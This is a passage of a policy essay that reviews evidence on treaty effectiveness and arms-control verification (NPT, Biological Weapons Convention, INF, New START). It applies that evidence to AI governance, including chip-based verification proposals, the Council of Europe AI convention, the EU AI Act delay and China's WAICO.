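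Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty from 1948 until 1995, had two of the largest intended effects on social conditions and civil liberties. It was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

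The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Joining it was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join for the diplomatic rewards, much as Hathaway suggested for the torture convention.

Trade treaties may work better than human rights treaties partly because members can raise their own tariffs when another member breaks a promise. Governments have no similar way to respond when another government violates a human rights treaty.

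Studies disagree even about trade. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little sign that members of the world trade system traded more than other countries. Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers replied in 2007 that he had wrongly counted as non-members many countries and territories that had the rights and duties of members without formally joining. After reclassifying these, they found a substantial increase in trade.

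The synthesis also found larger effects in studies that measured change from the date countries signed a treaty. The effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and disappeared when measured from entry into force, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier and Hoffman think that governments may change more because of the discussions and expectations surrounding a treaty than because of its legal force. If so, a non-binding agreement might achieve some of the same effect. But some governments may comply early because they expect to be bound later, as with the IMF's currency rule, and legal force would then be part of the cause.

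### Objections to combining such different treaties

The average effect of a tariff treaty, an arms treaty and a children's rights treaty may not match the effect of any of them. An environmental average close to zero could include a successful ozone treaty and several useless agreements on other subjects. The title of the synthesis is also stronger than its results justify. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many of the treaties outside trade and finance either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

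An average can also hide differences between members of the same treaty. An analysis in Good Authority of the Minimum Age Convention, which limits child labour, adjusts for the fact that countries do not join at random. Child labour fell significantly in democracies that ratified the convention, but ratification made no meaningful difference in non-democracies. Democracies with a lot of child labour were less willing to ratify, while non-democracies joined regardless of how much they had.

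Another difficulty is that even a modest effect can produce a high Z-statistic when the data are good. Trade researchers can often draw on records of trade between thousands of pairs of countries, while a study of torture has to rely on much cruder scores. Trade and finance treaties may therefore appear more effective partly because researchers have better data on them.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) is the plan for the review, published in advance. The team intended to combine studies of a broad range of treaties and expected the results to vary a lot. They planned to investigate why through meta-regression, which tests whether studies with certain features report larger effects. They also planned to express the results as differences in standard deviations, which would have shown the size of each effect more directly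 than Z-statistics.

Meta-regression is a reasonable way to address the complaint about variety, but 53 treaties is a small sample for it. Human rights treaties, for example, usually come from the UN, involve many countries and lack strong penalties. If they have weak effects, it is hard to tell which of these features is responsible. The synthesis found weaker effects for treaties that came from larger negotiations, perhaps because governments weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

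No synthesis of similar breadth appears to have replaced this one by late 2026. More recent criticism of environmental treaties is mostly argument. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, writing in *Nature* after talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, said most environmental treaties had been ineffective. They blamed "institutional paralysis", in which governments hold many meetings but change little outside them.

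### Enforcement and transparency

For treaties outside trade and finance, the synthesis examined four features that negotiators can choose: enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion), complaint procedures, oversight by a treaty body, and transparency requirements such as reporting. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement made no difference to trade and finance treaties, perhaps because their members already have enough reason to comply.

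The finding on enforcement supports Downs and colleagues, who argued that deep agreements need penalties. But governments choose which penalties to accept, and if they agree to sanctions only in treaties they already intend to keep, the sanctions will look more effective than they are. Sanctions could also look less effective than they are if negotiators reserve them for the problems on which cheating is most tempting. Adding a sanctions clause to an existing treaty might therefore achieve more or less than the synthesis suggests.

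The pooled studies offer no evidence that reporting achieves much by itself, but a treaty with penalties still needs some way to detect breaches, because members cannot punish a breach they do not know about. An AI agreement that requires governments to publish reports, but gives other members no way to respond to them, would be weaker than one with penalties.

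## Compliance when security is at stake: nuclear and biological weapons treaties

Governments can impose tariffs on a country that breaks a trade agreement, but a country that secretly builds a banned weapon may gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices. Rivals that kept to the agreement then lack the weapons to respond. Governments are therefore reluctant to rely on an arms agreement unless they can check that the other side is complying.

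### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspections that deter cheating also reveal things that would help in a war, such as where an army is weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity of arms control, because a state could always let its rival inspect.

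In a simplified version of their model, a state has no reason to cheat if

[*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

where *s* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, *d* the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, *R* the benefit of the agreement that a cheater would lose, *G* the gain from having the weapon instead of being caught and punished, and *k* the cost of the programme. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the other side finds out either when the weapon appears or when its monitoring detects the programme.

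Suppose *R* is 30, *G* is 100 and *k* is 5. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of success, the other side needs at least a 38% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the required chance of detection rises to 76%. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 25 to the inspecting state. The table compares three kinds of monitoring, again with invented numbers.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Gain from exploiting what inspectors learn | Agreement possible at 20% chance of success? | At 30%? |
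| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and spies only | 25% | 0 | No, detection is too weak | No, detection is too weak |
| Visits to declared sites | 45% | 10 | Yes | No, detection is too weak |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 85% | 40 | No, inspections are too revealing | No, inspections are too revealing |

In the last row, the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses the inspections. If inspections revealed only whether that state was complying, both agreements would be possible. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, this is true no matter how tempting the weapon is.

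Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, including his palaces and the security office that both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. He had reason to worry, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

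The great powers avoided the problem when they limited their large warships in 1922 and 1930. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies could check compliance without inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the same governments could not agree on them. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had run down, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

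The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the races the trade-off explains. Other influences matter too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for instance after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

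### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites alone cannot show what a nuclear programme is for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, therefore combined a ban with inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either.

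Governments also joined under pressure from the two superpowers, whose position the treaty protected. The scholar Hedley Bull, cited in an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, observed at the time that the period's arms agreements served the superpowers' joint interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power". India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

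The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, measure the material and use seals and cameras to detect any diversion to weapons. The agency cannot punish a violator itself, but its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

West Germany shows why governments accepted inspections. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that such inspections were tolerable because nuclear plants are few and fairly isolated. Visiting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

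The early inspections concentrated on declared sites and could miss secret work elsewhere. Iraq came close to building a bomb before 1991, even though it was a member. In response, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but members can decline to sign it. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work.

As with the IMF's currency rule, it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining. Countries that did not want nuclear weapons had little reason to stay out. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this problem by matching members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood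 of ratifying the treaty and were similar in other measured conditions.

After matching, non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. This is a large effect, especially since the synthesis of 224 treaty studies found no measurable average effect for security treaties.

But as with the currency rule, matching can't account for hidden motives, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far but suggests that the question may be impossible to settle with such data. Secret programmes have uncertain start dates, and few countries have ever built a bomb. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks indicate that a hidden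 influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

The CSIS analysis also describes how joining a treaty can lock in later governments. A new government may regret that its predecessor joined, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that might respond with sanctions or force.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, when the IAEA found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

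That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, claiming it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors had detected the false declaration more than a decade earlier, but other governments failed to agree on a response that would stop the programme.

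In the treaty's first fifty years, North Korea was the only member to withdraw. No country had managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

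The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it.

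Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992 and said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

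The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so its compliance is little evidence of the convention's effect. The convention failed to stop the Soviet programme. Inspections might have made that programme harder to hide, but they would have had to cover vaccine plants and research laboratories as well as military sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

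### How the US–Russian limits ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because their launchers moved. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the inspections ended as planned in 2001.

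In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends to comply with arms control agreements long after opponents have stopped. The United States remained a party to the INF Treaty for another five years, which supports this complaint. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the Russian missile. It had also objected that China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely. The Senate had approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, but the president withdrew without asking for another vote.

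New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits, but each had to rely mostly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

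New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the main limits informally for another year, but Donald Trump did not formally accept. Trump wanted an agreement that included China and called New START badly negotiated, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). China refused because it had an estimated 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had about 4,000 each. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on US or Russian strategic weapons.

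*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. After six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

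### Lessons that AI researchers draw

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls to find lessons for AI. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. They also recommend offering members a share of the technology's benefits, as the IAEA does, and employing enough technical experts to keep the rules up to date. Five case studies cannot show how much each feature contributed, but the Soviet biological programme is good evidence for the need for strong verification.

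Other researchers look for something in AI that inspectors could track as they track uranium, usually the specialised chips that train the most capable models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each such chip that could confirm how the chip had been used. An international body would oversee production and keep a registry of chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for secret stockpiles, much as they do for nuclear weapons.

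The body would also take apart a small random sample of chips. If it examined one in every 1,000 chips, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with if a cheat had altered 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if the cheat had altered one. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

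Vaynman and Volpe think treaties limiting military AI would face much greater obstacles than nuclear treaties did. They examined how easily outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 technologies from the civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range ballistic missiles) | Agreement possible with little or no inspection (warships) |
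| Military use hard to recognise | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states may accept (nuclear technology) | Agreement rare (cyber weapons, modern satellites) |

They expect AI to fall in the last group. The same model may help a company write software and an army choose targets, and inspectors might have to examine its inner workings to tell the two uses apart. That could expose other military systems and commercial products. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one, and the United States was unwilling to let Soviet inspectors look closely enough to determine a spacecraft's purpose.

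AI's economic value adds to the difficulty. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its nuclear power stations, but a limit on the most capable AI models would also limit their use in medicine and industry. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that AI's military effects will resemble those of electricity more than those of any single weapon. Electricity changed warfare gradually and in many ways, and the countries that gained most had strong electrical industries. If AI follows this pattern, governments will struggle to find one dangerous product to ban.

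Private companies build most frontier AI, while governments ran or closely controlled most nuclear programmes when the NPT began. A government that accepts a limit on AI must therefore impose it on companies that may understand the technology better than its officials do. Private ownership could make inspections easier, since a purely commercial site holds fewer military secrets. But some AI companies also supply armed forces, and all of them have trade secrets. The chemical industry won limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its own trade secrets.

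Models are also harder to count than warheads because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit on chips would need regular revision. It would also do little about models that already exist.

Aarne and Petrie's processor could weaken the objection about secrecy if it confirmed that a company was following the rules without revealing the company's model, as the INF sensor did for missiles. But rival governments would have to trust the hardware, and Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough.

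Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they may have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Other states can often see a weapon's effects without inspecting the factory that made it, but only after the weapon has been used. Detecting a violation at that point would be little help with an AI system that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used it.

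## The first AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two AI treaties concluded so far do not need inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention sets principles for how public authorities and companies use AI, but excludes national defence. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement creates a body through which members are to share the technology. Governments can join either treaty without revealing military secrets, so the treaties avoid one of the main obstacles to arms control. But they also do not cover the uses of AI on which rivals would find it hardest to trust each other.

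### What the convention requires

A Council of Europe committee wrote the convention between 2022 and March 2024. Eleven non-member states took part, according to Data Phoenix: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities, industry and international bodies also contributed, but governments controlled the text.

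The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. If a welfare office uses an AI system to pick out benefit claims for investigation, the state must make sure that someone assesses and documents the system's risks before and after the office starts using it. Claimants must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that the system substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to an authority that can act. The state must also consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that it should ban them, but it may conclude that none are.

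These duties are broad, and a state with good laws may already meet most of them. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing laws count. According to the official explanatory report, the convention creates no new human rights obligations and is meant to help states carry out those they already have. The convention sets no numerical limits on error rates or computing power that an outsider could check.

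For all other private companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, as Norway has promised, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine prefers. According to the explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones. A job applicant rejected by a company's AI system might therefore have a legal right to an explanation in one country and only an industry code to rely on in another. A party can change its choice by amending its declaration.

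The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't define those interests, so each government will initially decide what they cover. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore do little to constrain a company training a frontier model that it has not released.

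The Conference of the Parties is the only international body that oversees the convention. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot hear complaints from individuals. Each party must also have an independent body at home to oversee compliance. Parties that are not members of the Council of Europe must help pay for international monitoring, according to the organisation.

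The Council of Europe's other treaties show that it could have given the AI convention stronger oversight. Its 1995 framework convention on national minorities has an independent committee of experts that visits countries and publishes its findings. The European Convention on Human Rights has a court, which ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom Moscow police had located with facial recognition. Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before and ignored the ruling. In the remaining member states, though, the human rights convention offers a stronger remedy against police use of AI than the AI convention.

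### How the search for American support shaped the text

The first public draft, from June 2022, was much more demanding. It applied directly to companies as well as governments. It gave people specific rights, including to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. It also classified AI systems by risk and provided for bans on the riskiest. Drafters removed the risk levels early on. In July 2023 they removed the specific rights and the direct regulation of companies.

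The negotiators wanted the United States to join, and they appear to have changed the text to make this possible. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported in January 2023 that the US government had asked to move the drafting to a group without campaigners because it did not want its positions to become public. A year later, Euractiv reported that the United States was pressing for a treaty that covered only public bodies unless a government chose to add companies. The European Commission resisted. The final text gives every party a duty concerning companies but lets each decide how to meet it, which looks like a compromise.

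The compromise suited the Biden administration, which could regulate federal agencies' use of AI without Congress but needed new legislation to impose similar duties on all American companies. In March 2024 it issued rules requiring agencies to assess AI systems that affected people's rights. Another clause, the only reservation the convention allows, lets countries with federal systems limit what they promise on behalf of their states or regions. This helps countries where the states make much of the law.

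American pressure is only part of the explanation. In December 2020, before formal negotiations began, the Council of Europe's feasibility study had considered a framework convention with broad principles. Its reasons were that detailed rules might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid regulation might hold back innovation. The convention excludes defence because the Council's founding statute puts defence outside its remit. Governments' negotiating positions are still confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments wanted a weaker text and were content to let the United States ask for it.

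The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the draft convention was too general and largely declaratory, and that parties would apply it differently. Supporters could answer that a strict treaty without the United States would not cover many of the leading AI companies. That argument justifies weakening the text only if the United States eventually joins. It signed on the first day but has not ratified. Governments made a similar concession in 1994, when they rewrote the law of the sea's rules on deep-sea mining to satisfy Washington, and the Senate has still not approved that treaty.

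### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, and only the EU had ratified. The table uses the signing dates in the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Signed in | Council of Europe members | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
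| 2026, to 23 October | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | None |

Some websites wrongly say that the convention is already in force. In August 2025, for example, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that it would take effect that November after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch table shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and it does not list France.

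France is missing because the EU joined on behalf of its members, none of which has signed separately. This makes it harder for the convention to take effect. At least three ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states, and 27 of the 46 are in the EU. Unless some EU members join separately, all three will have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

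The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in November 2001, needed the same number of ratifications as the AI convention, including three from member states. It had four after about two years and took effect in July 2004. The AI convention is slow by comparison, but many of its signatories are small countries whose officials may be waiting to see how the EU applies its own rules, and a few ratifications could quickly change that. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006, so the Senate will sometimes approve a Council of Europe treaty.

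The pattern so far fits Mujib Jimoh's description of the convention as "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. The idea that law can influence behaviour by expressing approval or disapproval is older. In *A Theory of Expressive International Law* (2007), Alex Geisinger and Michael Ashley Stein argue that states care about the esteem of other states and learn from a treaty which conduct will earn it. If they are right, the AI convention could affect governments before it takes effect and without any penalties.

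A treaty can send a signal without changing what anyone does. If the convention is having an expressive effect, we would expect ministers to cite it when they propose national laws, courts to use it to interpret older rights, and governments to drop projects that would embarrass them as signatories.

Jimoh's description could also become outdated. Governments often start with a framework convention and add stricter rules later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, and the stricter Montreal Protocol followed two years later. However, ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers, who could expect substitutes soon, whereas AI has many developers and no substitute. The minorities convention has had no such protocol in three decades.

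### The EU's postponement of its AI Act

Besides lock-in, the EU had a clear reason to support the convention. A convention compatible with the EU's AI Act could bring other countries closer to European rules without requiring much of the EU itself. When the EU signed, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the Act "goes global", according to Eunews.

The convention might still have helped protect the AI Act's rules from later changes. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and imposes its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. A law postponing the high-risk duties came into force ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention and promised to apply it to companies through the Act. *EU Digital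 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems for sensitive uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, benefits, border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

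The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The change left in place the Act's existing bans and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, so the delay will exempt more systems.

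The convention did not prevent the EU from postponing one set of rules by 12 or 16 months. It was not in force, so the EU had only a signatory's duty not to defeat its purpose, and a delay of that length hardly does that. Even if the convention had been in force, the EU would have had a good defence, because the convention contains no deadline for regulating companies and no list of high-risk systems. The EU could also have pointed to its data protection and discrimination laws, since the EU's declaration says that other EU law may help implement the convention.

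A future European majority could probably go much further. If it repealed the Act's rules for companies, it could amend the declaration to say it was now taking "other appropriate measures". It would find it harder to remove safeguards on public authorities, because the convention applies to them directly. But EU data protection law already gives people some protection against automated decisions by those authorities, so the convention would matter most if a government weakened both the safeguards and that law.

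In principle, EU law gives treaties more force than this suggests. An agreement the EU has ratified binds its institutions and ranks above its regulations, so once the convention is in force, the EU's Court of Justice could strike down a regulation that conflicts with it. But the court does this only if the treaty's nature and wording allow it. In a 2008 case brought by the shipping industry, it refused to test an EU pollution law against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because that convention was not designed to give rights directly to individuals. The court could raise the same objection to the AI convention's general principles.

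The postponement is also a weak test of lock-in because von der Leyen led the Commission both when the EU signed the convention and when the Commission proposed the delay, so there was no successor to bind. The delay shows only that the convention did not prevent a moderate change that its supporters wanted. A better test would be whether the convention made some members of a new majority hesitate if that majority tried to repeal the Act.

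The EU's AI Act constrains national governments much more than the convention does. As an EU regulation, it applies in every member state without national legislation, and national courts must follow it even if a later national law contradicts it. If a government fails to apply the Act, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. Companies that use banned AI practices risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. To repeal the Act, a new French government would have to persuade the Commission to propose the change, then win a majority in the European Parliament and enough support from other governments. It could stop being bound by the Act on its own only by leaving the EU, which normally takes two years, whereas a party can leave the AI convention on about three months' notice.

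A single member state therefore cannot get out of a regulation on its own, but the EU institutions that made it can change it together, as they did in 2026. A treaty with firm deadlines for companies could have made that change harder, because the EU would have needed the other parties' consent or had to break its commitment. But the negotiators had removed most of the detail that could have had this effect.

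### What WAICO offers and what it asks for

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The agreement creates an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an article from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. Клерк.ру also lists joint research and education, the coordination of national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

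These accounts describe a duty to cooperate, which a member could meet in many ways. None of them mentions a limit on what members may build or how they may use AI, or an inspector, a court or a penalty. The goal of "safe" AI could later lead to common standards, but no account says that members must follow the organisation's recommendations.

How Russia joined supports this reading. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty if it needs changes to federal law, transfers state powers to an international organisation or makes that organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted the WAICO agreement by decree, without a vote in parliament, so it apparently judged that the agreement did none of these things. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, but China also has to host the organisation.

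Three days after China's vote, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would continue working to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Members had held a first meeting in Beijing by the time Tehran Times published *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The meeting does not establish whether the organisation's treaty has taken effect, because a new organisation can meet and plan programmes before then.

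The original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

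Iran gave the most specific reasons for joining. At the Beijing meeting, Iranian foreign ministry official Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for fair and affordable access to AI models, infrastructure and computing power, and criticised technological restrictions and unilateral sanctions. Another Iranian official said China had strong technology, while Iran could offer skilled people and places to apply it. Iran also proposed an AI ethics department within the organisation, which would not itself restrict members.

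Other leaders spoke more about status and representation. Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the Global South, the mostly poorer countries outside the Western alliances. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution in global AI. Founding membership offers a country with no large AI company a say in decisions that others would otherwise make without it.

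China's interests in WAICO go beyond helping poorer countries. Opening the Shanghai conference, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a rebuke to American policy. The commentary argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. If members train their officials in Chinese programmes and build public services on Chinese systems, they may adopt Chinese technical standards because changing later would be expensive. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China has also invited the United States to join, and describes WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

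WAICO's value to its members depends on whether they get anything that outsiders do not. Chinese companies already publish many of their models for anyone to download, so access to those models is little reason to join. Training places, subsidised computing or help with a national data centre would be better reasons. But American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, and Chinese companies also want those chips. China could also provide the same help through bilateral deals, as it has often done with roads and telephone networks. To show that WAICO has made a difference, researchers would have to find aid that members would not have received from China anyway.

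### Two shallow treaties with different purposes

| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely motives | The EU wants to spread its approach to AI; other signatories can show their support for human rights | China wants influence; many members want technology and a say in the rules |
| Depth | Low for states with strong existing laws, potentially higher for others | Little evidence of any limit on members' AI |
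| Enforcement | Reports to other parties and oversight at home, without international penalties | No penalties described; a member that left might lose benefits |
| Joined by late 2026 | EU | China and Russia |

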